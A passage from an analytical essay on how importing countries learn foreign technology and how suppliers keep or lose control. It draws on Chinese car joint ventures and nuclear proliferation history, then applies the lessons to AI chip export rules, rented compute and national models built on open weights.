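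In 1994 the State Council banned this kind of assembly. It also required research centres and the use of local parts, and capped foreign ownership at 50%. The state-owned Chinese partners were slow to produce cars of their own. SAIC and FAW launched their Roewe and Besturn brands in 2006, and Dongfeng followed in 2009. Even then, Roewe's first car was based on the Rover 75, a design SAIC had bought from a struggling British company. China lifted the ownership cap in 2022.

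Quality improved enormously in the meantime, according to surveys of new owners by the research company J.D. Power.

| Problems per 100 new cars | 2001–2003 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint-venture models | 276 | 95 |
| Domestic models from companies with a foreign partner | 485 | 123 |
| Domestic models from companies without one | 348 | 133 |

These averages do not measure how much the partnerships helped, because state companies with foreign partners differed from other carmakers in many ways. Bai and colleagues therefore compared strengths and weaknesses within each model, to set aside differences in overall quality. BMW's joint venture with Brilliance made cars with strong engines, while Toyota's with FAW made cars that used little fuel. If the Chinese partners were learning from these ventures, Brilliance's own cars should have relatively strong engines and FAW's should have relatively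 good fuel economy.

Bai and colleagues found the expected pattern, but it was modest. When a joint-venture model scored one standard deviation higher on some aspect of quality, the Chinese partner's own models in the same class scored 0.098 standard deviations higher on it than other domestic models did. This resemblance was 17% as strong as the resemblance between two models from the same joint venture. In the version published in 2025, they attribute 8.3% of the quality improvement in the partners' models between 2001 and 2014 to learning through ownership, relative to domestic carmakers without a foreign partner.

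More than nine-tenths of the improvement therefore had other causes. Some of these could still be foreign, since the estimate leaves out anything that every Chinese carmaker learned from the foreign presence. Much of the knowledge seems to have spread through workers who changed jobs and through parts makers that supplied several companies. Formal patent transfers played almost no part. The partners' models also gradually came to resemble the joint ventures', as one would expect if engineers learned by watching production. The pattern held when the researchers looked only at ventures from the 1980s and 1990s. Most Chinese companies knew little about making cars then, so partners were less likely to have chosen each other for their particular strengths.

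### Learning in the wider economy

Other Chinese industries also learned from joint ventures. Jiang and colleagues matched records of all international joint ventures in China from 1998 to 2007 with data on companies' output and patents. They compared how each Chinese partner changed after forming a venture with how similar companies changed without one. Foreign investors tended to choose large, productive and innovative partners, so simply comparing partners with other companies would have exaggerated the benefits.

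*China's Joint Venture Policy and the International Transfer of Technology* (Jiang, Keller and colleagues, 2019) gives estimates from an early version of this work. Joint ventures were about 30% more productive than other Chinese companies. Their Chinese parent companies also gained, but by less, perhaps because foreign investors tried to keep their secrets inside the venture. When joint ventures' share of an industry's sales grew by 10%, the typical domestic company in that industry became about 10% more productive.

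More surprisingly, spillovers from foreign companies without a Chinese partner were about as large as those from joint ventures, and each accounted for around 10% of the growth in Chinese companies' productivity. Spillovers from joint ventures also increased after China joined the WTO and relaxed its demands. Tariffs, the protection of intellectual property and many other things changed in those years too, so this does not prove that compulsion was useless. But together with the small effect in the car industry, these results suggest that having foreign factories, with local workers and suppliers, mattered more than forcing their owners to take a partner.

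Prescott's estimates suggest a larger role for compulsory transfers. With Thomas Holmes and Ellen McGrattan, he built a model of the world economy in which a company can use one design in many countries, but must give some of it away to enter China. They inferred how strict China's demands were from how much foreign investment it received. In the model, Chinese companies had obtained more than half of their technology from foreign companies by 2010. Because foreign companies expected to lose some of the returns, they also invested less in new ideas, which left advanced countries with about 5% less knowledge than they would otherwise have had.

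These figures are less certain than the findings on cars because nobody observed the transfers directly. If something else discouraged foreign investment, such as poor courts, the model could wrongly count its effect as the effect of demands for technology. The estimates also don't show how much the compulsory joint ventures added. Even if Chinese companies got half their technology from abroad, most of them might have learned much of it without those ventures.

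### A simple model of supplier control

Foreign suppliers have less control over a country as it learns to make the technology itself. Suppose domestic factories could meet a share *s* of the country's need, with a product of quality *q* relative to the import. If foreign suppliers stop selling, the country can still add a fraction *sq* of the new capacity it had planned, so it loses 1 − *sq*.

The table uses invented numbers. It assumes the buyer has 1,000 machines, had planned to add 200 a year, and loses 5% of its stock to wear each year.

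| Stage | *s* | *q* | New capacity lost | Total capacity below plan after 1 year | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly imports | 0.1 | 0.3 | 97% | 17% | 52% |
| Production under licence | 0.6 | 0.6 | 64% | 11% | 34% |
| Domestic product | 1 | 0.9 | 10% | 2% | 5% |

When a supplier cuts off exports, equipment already installed keeps running, so even a buyer that imports nearly everything has only 17% less capacity than planned after a year. A cut-off therefore works slowly, unless the supplier can also withhold spare parts, repairs or software that the installed machines need.

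Quantity and quality both matter. Even if a government orders everyone to buy domestic machines and factories expand until *s* is 1, the buyer loses 70% of its new capacity when *q* is 0.3.

The formula assumes that two machines of half the quality can do the work of one good one. This might be roughly true of lorries, but engines that can't be certified add nothing to an airline's capacity, however many the factory makes. Similarly, a train with 95% domestic content can't run without its imported bearings, so local-content figures can make a country look much safer from a cut-off than it is.

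Threats also change *s* and *q*. Suppose a year's new capacity is worth $100 million, and a buyer producing under licence could reach the last row of the table by spending $10 million a year on domestic production. That would save it $54 million if a cut-off came. With a 5% chance of a cut-off each year, the expected saving is $2.7 million, well below the cost of the investment. If a threat raises the chance to 30%, the expected saving rises to $16.2 million and the investment is worthwhile. A supplier that wants to keep its customers dependent should therefore be cheap and reliable, and rarely threaten them.

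### Threats that work together

The formula covers one product, but a powerful state can threaten several separate economic relationships at once. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models a dominant country that gets its power by coordinating threats across them, and uses it to demand costly concessions, such as higher mark-ups or limits on imports. According to an IMF (2026) magazine article, such threats succeed only if the target is better off giving in than suffering what is threatened.

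For example, a cut-off would cost the licensed producer in the table $64 million. If the supplier's government demanded a concession worth $80 million, the buyer should refuse. If that government could also cut off foreign loans worth $30 million to the buyer, refusing would cost $94 million and the buyer should give in. Domestic production would help here too, because the two threats together would cost only $40 million in the last row of the table.

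The simple formula assumes that all foreign suppliers stop selling at the same time. If a supplier in another country fills the gap, the buyer loses much less, so a government that wants to use a cut-off needs either a monopoly or cooperative allies. Having four suppliers gave the railway ministry some protection before Chinese companies could build a complete train.

### Who can build at each stage

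At the introduction stage, a government has a good deal of control at home because it can decide who may import the technology and on what terms. But the foreign supplier can stop nearly all new production. A company that only assembles imported kits does not add to the number of builders, because it cannot continue without the kits.

During digestion, the supplier loses control over simple parts first, but it may keep a veto for years if it alone can make one component. The importing state often gains domestic control at this stage. For example, the Chinese partners in car ventures were state-owned, so officials had a say in the ventures' main decisions.

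The number of builders rises during absorption, when a domestic company becomes able to make the technology without the foreign company that taught it. Other companies may also become builders, because engineers change jobs and parts makers look for new customers. By 2014, 48 companies in China each made more than 10,000 passenger vehicles a year, including private carmakers that had never had a foreign partner. The state can still regulate all of these companies, but it no longer decides which ones have the knowledge.

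Re-innovation can turn the importing country into a supplier of equipment and training to other countries, where the sequence can begin again. The original supplier's contract may forbid exports of the original design, but it does not bind an unrelated company that has learned from former employees. A supplier that wants to limit the number of builders therefore has to act before absorption is complete, which may be years before a rival product appears.

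## What nuclear programmes show about supplier control

Since the 1950s, a few countries have sold reactors abroad while trying to stop their customers from building nuclear weapons. This is the best-documented case of states importing a dangerous technology and learning to make it themselves. The outcomes vary widely. India and Pakistan built weapons, while South Korea and Taiwan gave up their weapons programmes under pressure from a supplier.

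### Reactors, enrichment and reprocessing

Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, describe producing the explosive material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, as the hardest step in building a nuclear weapon. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. An enrichment plant raises this share, usually to 3–5% for power-station fuel and about 90% for a weapon. The same machines can produce both, and enriching uranium to 4.5% takes about three-quarters of the work needed to reach 90%.

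Reactors produce plutonium as they run, but it stays inside intensely radioactive used fuel until a reprocessing plant separates it chemically. A country that has only a reactor therefore still needs a reprocessing plant, which is difficult to build, before it can obtain bomb material. A country with an enrichment plant may already have the equipment it needs and only have to run it for long enough.

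Supplier control also depends on the type of reactor. Most power stations use light-water reactors, which need enriched fuel that few countries make. Heavy-water reactors, whose water contains a heavier form of hydrogen, can run on natural uranium and are better suited to making plutonium for weapons. Suppliers worry most about enrichment and reprocessing, and Carnegie Endowment (2017) notes that the United States has tried to keep both technologies even from its closest partners.

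### India's research reactor

In 1956 Canada agreed to give India a 40-megawatt research reactor, later called CIRUS, and the United States supplied the heavy water for it. India promised to use both only for peaceful purposes, but neither supplier obtained a right to inspect.

CIRUS started up in 1960. Because it ran on natural uranium, Indian engineers could make its fuel themselves, and by the mid-1960s they had also built a reprocessing plant. A reactor of this kind makes roughly one gram of plutonium per megawatt of heat per day. If CIRUS ran 70% of the time, it would make about 10 kilograms a year, compared with the roughly 6 kilograms in the bomb dropped on Nagasaki.

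In 1971 Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, warned India that a nuclear explosion would make Canada reconsider its cooperation. India tested a device anyway in May 1974, using plutonium from CIRUS, and called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". India's reading of its promise was self-serving, but the agreements had not clearly ruled out such a test.

Canada suspended its nuclear aid within days of India's 1974 nuclear test. The loss set back India's power programme, and a reactor that Canadians had been helping to build in Rajasthan did not enter service until 1981. But Canada could not take back the plutonium or what Indian engineers had learned.

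The United States seemed to have a stronger hold over India's power station at Tarapur, which ran on American enriched fuel. A 1978 US law allowed such exports only if the customer opened all its nuclear sites to inspection. India refused, American deliveries stopped in 1980, and France took over the supply two years later.

### Pakistan's centrifuges

Pakistan began a weapons programme in January 1972. Its first power reactor, which Canada had supplied under international inspection, started operating that December. Pakistan also ordered a reprocessing plant from France, subject to inspection, but France withdrew in 1978 under American pressure. The inspections and the French withdrawal held back Pakistan's plutonium route to a bomb for years.

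Pakistan had by then found another route through A. Q. Khan, a metallurgist who had worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company. Urenco uses gas centrifuges, which are fast-spinning cylinders that separate light uranium atoms from heavier ones. Khan went home at the end of 1975. According to the campaign group Public Citizen, a 1980 Dutch government report found that he had at least tried to get secret information but did not establish whether he had succeeded. Carnegie Endowment (2013) says outright that agents of Pakistan stole the technology. Since Urenco had not agreed to the transfer, it could not attach any conditions.

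The designs were still hard to put into practice. Pakistan bought equipment piece by piece from Western companies and assembled the centrifuges at Kahuta. Kroenig (2009) explains in *Importing the Bomb* that centrifuge cylinders spin at about 300 metres a second and that inexperienced engineers often crash them. Between 1981 and 1986, China supplied enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a bomb design, and its technicians stayed until the enrichment plant was fully working. Pakistan probably assembled its first weapon in 1990, and it tested several in 1998.

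The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979, then waived the sanctions because it wanted Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Pakistan later became a supplier itself through A. Q. Khan's network, which passed nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea between 1987 and 2002.

### South Korea and Taiwan

Canada also supplied Taiwan with a research reactor much like CIRUS, and Taiwan began a weapons programme before it had any power reactors. It then started an ambitious nuclear power programme because it imported more than 80% of its energy. When officials met in 1977 to discuss American demands, most argued that Taiwan had to accept them. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, quotes them as reasoning that nuclear plants would soon provide half the island's electricity and that the United States controlled the fuel.

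Taiwan stopped its weapons work but secretly resumed some of it in the 1980s. The United States forced it to close the research reactor in 1988, after a senior Taiwanese scientist defected with evidence. Taiwan's dependence on American fuel gave the United States a way to punish the breach but did not reveal it.

South Korea ordered a reprocessing plant from France in the mid-1970s. Canada threatened to withhold power reactors if the order went ahead, and the United States threatened to cut off nuclear supplies. South Korea had just learned from the 1973 oil crisis how vulnerable its energy imports were, and it cancelled the order in 1976.

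Both countries also relied on the United States for their defence, so fuel was not the only source of pressure. Miller accepts that threats to withdraw protection and aid were crucial. He calls the two countries easy cases for his argument because friends of the United States were more likely to give in.

In *Moving Beyond Pretense*, Sokolski lists South Korea among American failures to stop countries making nuclear fuel. That is too harsh a judgement of what happened in the 1970s, but South Korea was not completely restrained. In 2004 it disclosed that its scientists had secretly separated a little plutonium in 1982 and enriched a little uranium in 2000.

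### Does assistance lead to weapons?

Kroenig tested whether sensitive assistance makes a country more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. He uses the term for help designing a bomb, the supply of a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or help building an enrichment or reprocessing plant. His data cover 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. He used hazard models, which estimate the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened already, and controlled for factors including wealth, industry, rivalries and alliances.

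Countries that had received sensitive nuclear assistance were about eight times as likely to acquire nuclear weapons in a given year as similar countries that had not. Among countries that already had a weapons programme, recipients were about four times as likely to acquire them. Kroenig got a similar result when he matched recipients with the non-recipients most like them.

The direction of this result is plausible, but its size is very uncertain. Only nine countries acquired weapons in the period, and only three of those (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive assistance. Given the standard error Kroenig reports, the true figure could plausibly be between about two and 28 times. Suppliers may also have chosen to help especially determined countries, which the controls could capture only in part. Kroenig also excludes reactors, so his recipients do not include India, the clearest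 case of a weapon that began with an import.

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, defined assistance much more broadly. He studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000. He found that even training scientists or supplying research and power reactors made a country more likely to seek nuclear weapons and eventually to acquire them.

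Kroenig and three others published responses in a 2010 *Correspondence* with Fuhrmann. The disagreement depends heavily on what counts as assistance. Miller objects that agreements are often not carried out. More than 20 of the countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began to build a power reactor.

Miller therefore counted power reactors that were running or under construction between 1954 and 2000. Countries that had one began a weapons programme in 0.51% of years, against 0.20% for the rest. These percentages represent only about four programmes in countries with reactors and eleven in the others. Once Miller took wealth and industry into account, the odds of starting a programme were 40% higher for countries with reactors, an effect he could not distinguish from zero. In seven of his nine models, countries with reactors had slightly lower odds. Attempts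 to get the bomb succeeded in four of the nine cases where the country had a nuclear power programme at the time, and in three of the eight where it did not.

With so few cases, Miller cannot rule out a moderate effect, but he makes a good case against a large one. He suggests that power programmes give a country useful skills but also attract attention and make sanctions more damaging. Among the years in which a country pursued weapons, the United States imposed sanctions in 29% of those with a power programme and 9% of those without one.

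Miller also examined 60 declassified American intelligence assessments. When a country had a nuclear power programme, the assessments underestimated its weapons programme in 15% of cases and exaggerated it in 48%. When it had no power programme, they underestimated its weapons programme in 52% of cases and exaggerated it in 15%. The attention drawn by a power programme seems to have made analysts more suspicious but not much more accurate.

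Together, the studies support strict limits on enrichment and reprocessing more strongly than limits on power reactors. Fuhrmann's results and the Indian case are still good reasons not to treat a reactor as harmless, especially if it runs on fuel the buyer can make.

### What sanctions and technology controls can do

In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller (2014) argues that counting how often sanctions stop a programme makes them look less useful than they are. A government that fears sanctions may never start a weapons programme. Those that start anyway tend to expect that they can withstand sanctions, so imposing them fails. Miller found that since the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat credible, American sanctions had deterred other countries from starting programmes but had not stopped those already under way.

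A determined country may not need much foreign help, as American officials foresaw early on. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that US authorities in occupied West Germany blocked a sale of centrifuges to Brazil in 1954. By 1960 an American report, now in a Wilson Center archive, warned that centrifuges might allow 20 to 30 countries to make uranium for weapons.

*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argues that most countries can now build centrifuges without outside help. Kemp studied the history of centrifuge development in 20 countries, 13 of which built enrichment plants without outside help, according to a summary by Jenkins in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) puts that count at 14, and MIT News' *3 Questions* refers to 21 programmes. Kemp and his colleagues also interviewed technical directors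 from nearly a dozen countries and examined what a basic centrifuge requires. He concludes that the technical barrier disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s, because ordinary machine tools and engineering skills improved everywhere while the centrifuge design stayed much the same.

Kemp still sees the need for good management as a barrier, and says it stopped Libya and possibly Iraq. He also accepts that controls slow countries down and make high-performance machines harder to build. His evidence concerns the ability to enrich uranium, and most countries that gained this ability never used it to build a bomb. Italy and Sweden, for instance, developed centrifuges but not bombs. He therefore wants governments to focus on why countries want nuclear weapons.

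Kroenig's and Kemp's accounts can be reconciled, because outside help can greatly speed up a nuclear programme even if the country could eventually manage alone. Much of the help in Kroenig's data also came before or while centrifuges were, by Kemp's account, becoming easier to build. Supplier controls therefore probably delayed programmes longer in 1960 than they do now.

### When suppliers could restrain a buyer

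In Sweden, the fifth case, the United States relied more on low prices than on threats. Sweden planned to make plutonium for weapons as a by-product of nuclear power, but its reactors used American heavy water. By 1963 Swedish officials had decided that light-water reactors made more financial sense, partly because the United States deliberately kept enriched fuel cheap. Buying the fuel meant accepting inspections, and Sweden became steadily more dependent on American technology. This was one of several reasons it never built a bomb.

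| Country | Inspection agreed before delivery? | What suppliers could stop | Other sources | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Not for CIRUS | Help with power reactors, but not fuel for CIRUS | Its own uranium; France for Tarapur | Test in 1974 |
| Pakistan | For its reactor, but not for the stolen designs | Some parts, and American aid | China and many parts makers | Weapon by about 1990 |
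| South Korea | Yes | Power reactors, fuel and military protection | France, until South Korea cancelled the order | Gave up its programme in the 1970s |
| Taiwan | Yes | Fuel and military protection | None ready to replace the United States | Gave up in the 1970s and again in 1988 |
| Sweden | Yes, for American fuel | Heavy water and enriched fuel | None as cheap | Never built a weapon |

The cases suggest that suppliers can restrain a buyer effectively only if it accepts inspection before delivery, while it still wants something from them. Canada had little to bargain with once CIRUS was running.

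The supplier must also be able to cut off something the buyer continues to need. Light-water reactors fit this condition well because few owners can make their own fuel, so their domestic share *s* in the simple model of supplier control is close to zero. Inspection still helps when the buyer does not depend on the supplier in this way, but inspections of Pakistan's reactor did not stop the country from enriching uranium elsewhere.

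Finally, supplier control works only if no other supplier is willing to fill the gap, as France did at Tarapur. Suppliers can prevent this by acting together. Countries founded the Nuclear Suppliers Group in response to India's nuclear test, and since 1992 the group has asked its members to require inspection of all of a customer's nuclear sites. In 2017, 11 of the 12 countries that made light-water fuel belonged to the group.

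Restraining a customer requires a supplier to be willing as well as able. The United States had influence over Pakistan in the 1980s but chose to use it against the Soviet Union rather than to restrain Pakistan's nuclear programme. Five cases are too few to show how much each condition matters, especially since all three countries that held back were friendly to the United States.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

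The biggest difference between model weights and enriched uranium is that anyone who holds the weights can copy them. Inspectors can compare the uranium an enrichment plant received with what it has left, but a similar check would not reveal a copied model. Giving a country the weights of a dangerous model is therefore worse, in this respect, than giving it enough uranium for one bomb.

Chips are more like nuclear equipment because inspectors can count them. But chips need no fuel from their maker, while a light-water reactor usually needs fresh fuel every year or two, so a stock of chips is closer to CIRUS than to Tarapur. Rented compute is more like reactor fuel, though the supplier can cut it off much faster.

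Civilian and dangerous uses are also harder to tell apart in AI. An inspector can test whether uranium is 4% or 90% enriched. But the same AI model may help one person study biology and another make a pathogen, and measuring its weights would not show which use its owner intends. A promise of peaceful use would therefore be even weaker for AI than it was for CIRUS. Inspectors would have to look at the size of training runs, the results of capability tests and who had access to the model.

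A country that can enrich uranium still has to produce enough material and build a weapon, which gives others time to respond. There may be much less time with AI, because a model that can carry out a major cyberattack is already dangerous on the day its training ends. The most capable AI models are also valuable commercial products, whereas few governments can make money from nuclear weapons. Threats of sanctions would probably deter fewer countries from starting AI programmes than nuclear ones, because many already have AI programmes and sanctions have a poor record against programmes already under way.

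Despite these differences, there is still a case for settling terms before delivery. It is strongest for weights, since a supplier cannot take back a copy. A supplier can also use a buyer's continued dependence on it for chips or compute to restrain that buyer, if other suppliers cooperate, but this leverage does not work on someone who already has the weights and enough chips to run them.

Supplying a country with chips also seems different from teaching it to make them, and sharing training methods similarly helps a buyer produce new models without the supplier.

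Kemp's warning that controls expire also applies to AI, though controls on some inputs will expire sooner than others. Basic centrifuges took about two decades to come within reach of most countries. Advanced chip-making may take as long to spread, but training methods improve much faster. A chip supplier might therefore keep its monopoly and still lose control over who can build a model that is dangerous by today's standards.

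## Staged import in AI: chips, open models and national models

Countries import frontier AI mainly as chips and model weights. A chip supplier can allow or refuse each shipment, so it may keep a buyer at the introduction stage for years. A buyer of open models receives the complete weights at once and can start modifying them the same day.

### Licences for the H200

In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200 chip. On 15 January 2026, the Commerce Department published a rule implementing the decision. Officials had previously reviewed such exports with a presumption of denial. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), they would now consider each application for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips on its merits.

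Under the rule, a seller could ship China no more than half as many chips as it shipped to American customers for use in the United States, and it could not take factory capacity away from those customers. Chinese buyers had to follow screening procedures, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips had to enter the United States for testing on their way to China, and they faced a 25% US tariff when they did.

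Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published licensing records for AI chip sales to China in November. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) says that companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips and that officials approved more than 879,000, about a quarter. Nvidia could send 75,000 H200 chips to each of Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026). AMD got approval to send similar quantities to subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent. Alibaba and Tencent are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

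The approvals are a poor measure of what China received. Lau and colleagues report that none of these chips had shipped by May. The first H200s reached Chinese companies in August, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the same Hopper generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. That sum would buy about 89,000 H200s at the January price, far fewer than the 600,000 reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. It isn't clear who had paid for the rest.

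On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the company gave no reason and did not say whether it would resume them. The chips brought in only about 2% of Nvidia's revenue for the quarter, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Lawmakers were already asking whether the company complied with export controls.

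By then, the Commerce Department could keep H200s out of Chinese data centres by refusing a licence, Nvidia by declining to ship, and Beijing by withholding import approval. Beijing may have been the strictest of the three. CNA cites a July report that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total.

Chinese companies can also buy chips too weak to need a licence. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, worth over $35 billion at list price. That is more than twice the value of the Hong Kong stockpile. The cards would be difficult to link for one large training run, but they could run finished models and free better chips for training.

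### The November rule on rented computing

In mid-November, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), announced an interim rule to stop companies from getting round the export restrictions by renting chips in data centres in third countries. The rule also formally cancelled the Biden administration's unenforced rule on where chips could go.

The new rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million units of computing power, as measured on the bureau's performance scale. The same applies to companies from several other countries, including Russia and Iran. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports an estimate that this limit equals about 750 H100s or H200s. At the usual 40% efficiency, those chips would take just over a year to perform 10²⁵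 operations. The limit is therefore high enough for experiments and modest models, but too low for frontier training.

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that whoever holds or is responsible for the chips must comply, including an operator that had no part in importing them and an American company running a data centre abroad. Separate data centres count as one if they share work. An operator also needs a licence to start serving Chinese customers with chips it installed years ago. Operators that already sell significant computing power to Chinese companies must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue, which means by mid-February 2027 if the rule took effect on 19 November as planned.

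Exporters must find out who will use the chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says they must keep records of a foreign data centre's checks on its customers, including who ultimately owns those customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter must resolve this before going ahead.

The bureau exempted data centres that Chinese companies use only to recommend products or content, provided the exporter reports the arrangement. An inspector who could see only that the chips were running would struggle to tell whether they were making recommendations or training AI models. Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence whatever their purpose, because officials think buyers there are more likely to divert them. Companies with American parents are exempt from this country-based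 requirement if their suppliers send monthly reports.

The rule's legal basis is weak. The bureau used to advise that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It also supported a bill that would have given it power over remote access, which suggests it doubted it already had that power. Congress did not pass the bill. A court could therefore strike down part of the rule. Foreign operators may comply anyway, because those that refuse could lose their supply of new Nvidia chips.

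Finding violations may be harder than punishing them. Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and a major Nvidia customer, was accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce agents investigated it for months before the case moved to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian companies to its trade blacklist only on 23 November 2026, after the press had made the affair a scandal.

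### Three bills before Congress

In early December Congress was preparing to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that the last senator whose approval the bills needed gave it on 3 December. The article relies on unnamed sources, and Congress had not published the final text. The defence bill has passed every year for half a century, so the chip bills are far more likely to become law than any of the proposals to license models.

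The AI Overwatch Act would forbid sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which is one generation newer than the H200. Eastland reports a ban of at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe a revised version that would ban the most advanced chips permanently. The act would also restrict remote access, which would give that part of the November rule a stronger legal basis.

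The Chip Security Act would require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. Nvidia and other companies had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but Nvidia later told some overseas cloud customers to install software that can do it. Knowing where a chip is would help to catch smugglers but would not show what the chip was being used to train.

The Match Act covers the machines that make chips. American officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, then impose controls on those countries' companies if necessary. An earlier version would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines it had already sold to China. The current version would instead require ASML to get American permission. The change helps ASML, but the act would let Washington affect equipment already running in China, which most chip controls cannot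 do.

### What a cut-off would cost China

In the simple model of supplier control, a buyer cut off by every foreign supplier loses 1 − *sq* of its planned new capacity, where *s* is its domestic share and *q* is the relative quality of its domestic chips. Nobody has published reliable figures for both *s* and *q* for China.

Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimate that Huawei will produce roughly 4% as much total compute as Nvidia, accounting for both the number of chips and their performance. If Chinese developers need a fifth of the computing power Nvidia sells worldwide, Huawei could meet only a fifth of that need, and China would lose 80% of its new capacity if it were cut off from Nvidia's chips. Other Chinese chipmakers would reduce the loss, but they compete with Huawei for scarce factory space.

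Market shares provide a second estimate. Morgan Stanley estimates that Chinese companies had less than half of China's AI chip market in 2025 and forecasts that they will have 86% by 2030, according to the Taiwanese site 聯合新聞網. Huawei's CloudMatrix system uses 384 chips to rival 72 of Nvidia's GB200s, so quality, *q*, is about 0.2 relative to the GB200. The GB200 is about two and a half times as fast as the H200, so *q* is about 0.5 relative to the H200.

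| Case | *s* | *q* | New capacity lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today, compared with the H200 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 75% |
| Today, compared with the GB200 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 90% |
| 2030, if *q* is 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.5 | 57% |
| 2030, if *q* is 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.2 | 83% |

These results are calculated from guesses. The true *s* is probably lower, because market share leaves out demand that suppliers can't meet, and a Huawei executive admits that Chinese demand far exceeds supply. The values of *q* also ignore software and reliability, which have caused Chinese developers a lot of trouble in training. Since the United States already forbids sales of Blackwell chips, the first row is the better guide to what China would lose if legal sales stopped today.

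A buyer would feel the loss quickly because AI capacity grows so fast. The earlier example assumed a buyer with 1,000 machines that planned to add 200 a year. If it planned to add 1,000 instead, as a fast-growing AI industry might, losing 75% of those additions would leave it 38% below plan after one year.

Huawei is trying to raise both numbers. According to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*, it has moved its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, forward to early 2027 and promises new generations in 2028 and 2029, each about twice as fast as the last. These gains will raise *q* only if Nvidia's chips improve more slowly. Huawei also plans to link as many as 100,000 chips in one cluster. DeepSeek wants at least 160,000 Huawei chips for a data centre in Inner Mongolia, but it plans to use them to run models and still relies largely on Nvidia for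 training.

Making enough chips is the larger problem. American controls prevent TSMC from making Huawei's best designs, and Chinese factories still depend on foreign lithography machines, much as the Chinese train still depended on imported bearings. A start-up backed by Huawei has built a prototype of a less advanced type of lithography machine, but analysts think it is years from matching ASML's production models. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to improve substantially by 2030 but not to catch up with Nvidia, because export controls limit its main ways of increasing output.

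### Building on someone else's weights

Models pass through the four stages much faster than chips do. A national laboratory can introduce a foreign open-weight model by downloading it and running it on its own servers. The laboratory then trains the model further on local material, such as newspapers and court records, and on examples of good answers in local languages. Later it may use the same general design but train its own weights from scratch, and finally develop better methods.

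Adapting an existing model takes far less computing than training one from scratch. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Training a model with 32 billion weights on another billion tokens therefore takes about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations, which one server with eight H100s could do in about 17 hours. Training it from scratch on 18 trillion tokens would take 18,000 times as much computing.

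Graylin and Rosenwasser note that Singapore's national model now builds on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, as does the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think. In June 2026 the city government of Rio de Janeiro also published a model based on Qwen.

Singapore's national programme began in 2023 by training its own small models for South-East Asian languages. It then got better results by adapting larger open models, first from Meta and Google and later Alibaba's Qwen. This was a reasonable way to spend a small budget, although it seems to reverse the usual import sequence. Each supplier had little control over the programme, because Singapore could switch to another model without asking permission.

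The Emirates moved in the opposite direction, from Qwen to a domestic base model. In September 2025, a university in Abu Dhabi and the technology company G42 released K2-Think, based on a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. Its successor, released a few months later, used a base model the university had trained itself. The developers had more money and chips than Singapore's programme, and adapting Qwen let them practise the later steps of training before they had a suitable base model of their own.

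Someone who downloads a model's weights doesn't necessarily learn how to produce them. Many developers publish weights without the training data or a full record of failed attempts, so a user can be like an engineer who has a finished turbine blade but not the method for casting it. But Chinese laboratories also publish many of their methods, and a researcher can test a change to a model in hours, while a factory may need months to test a change to a casting.

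A developer that can't get a model's weights may still be able to learn from it through distillation, by buying its answers and training on them. Keeping weights secret therefore slows imitators but doesn't stop them.

### South Korea's "from scratch" rule

South Korea wanted a national model built without foreign weights. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams to compete for state support, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research. The ministry planned to drop teams about every six months until two remained. It expected the teams to train their models from scratch, but had not said exactly which borrowed parts would break that rule.

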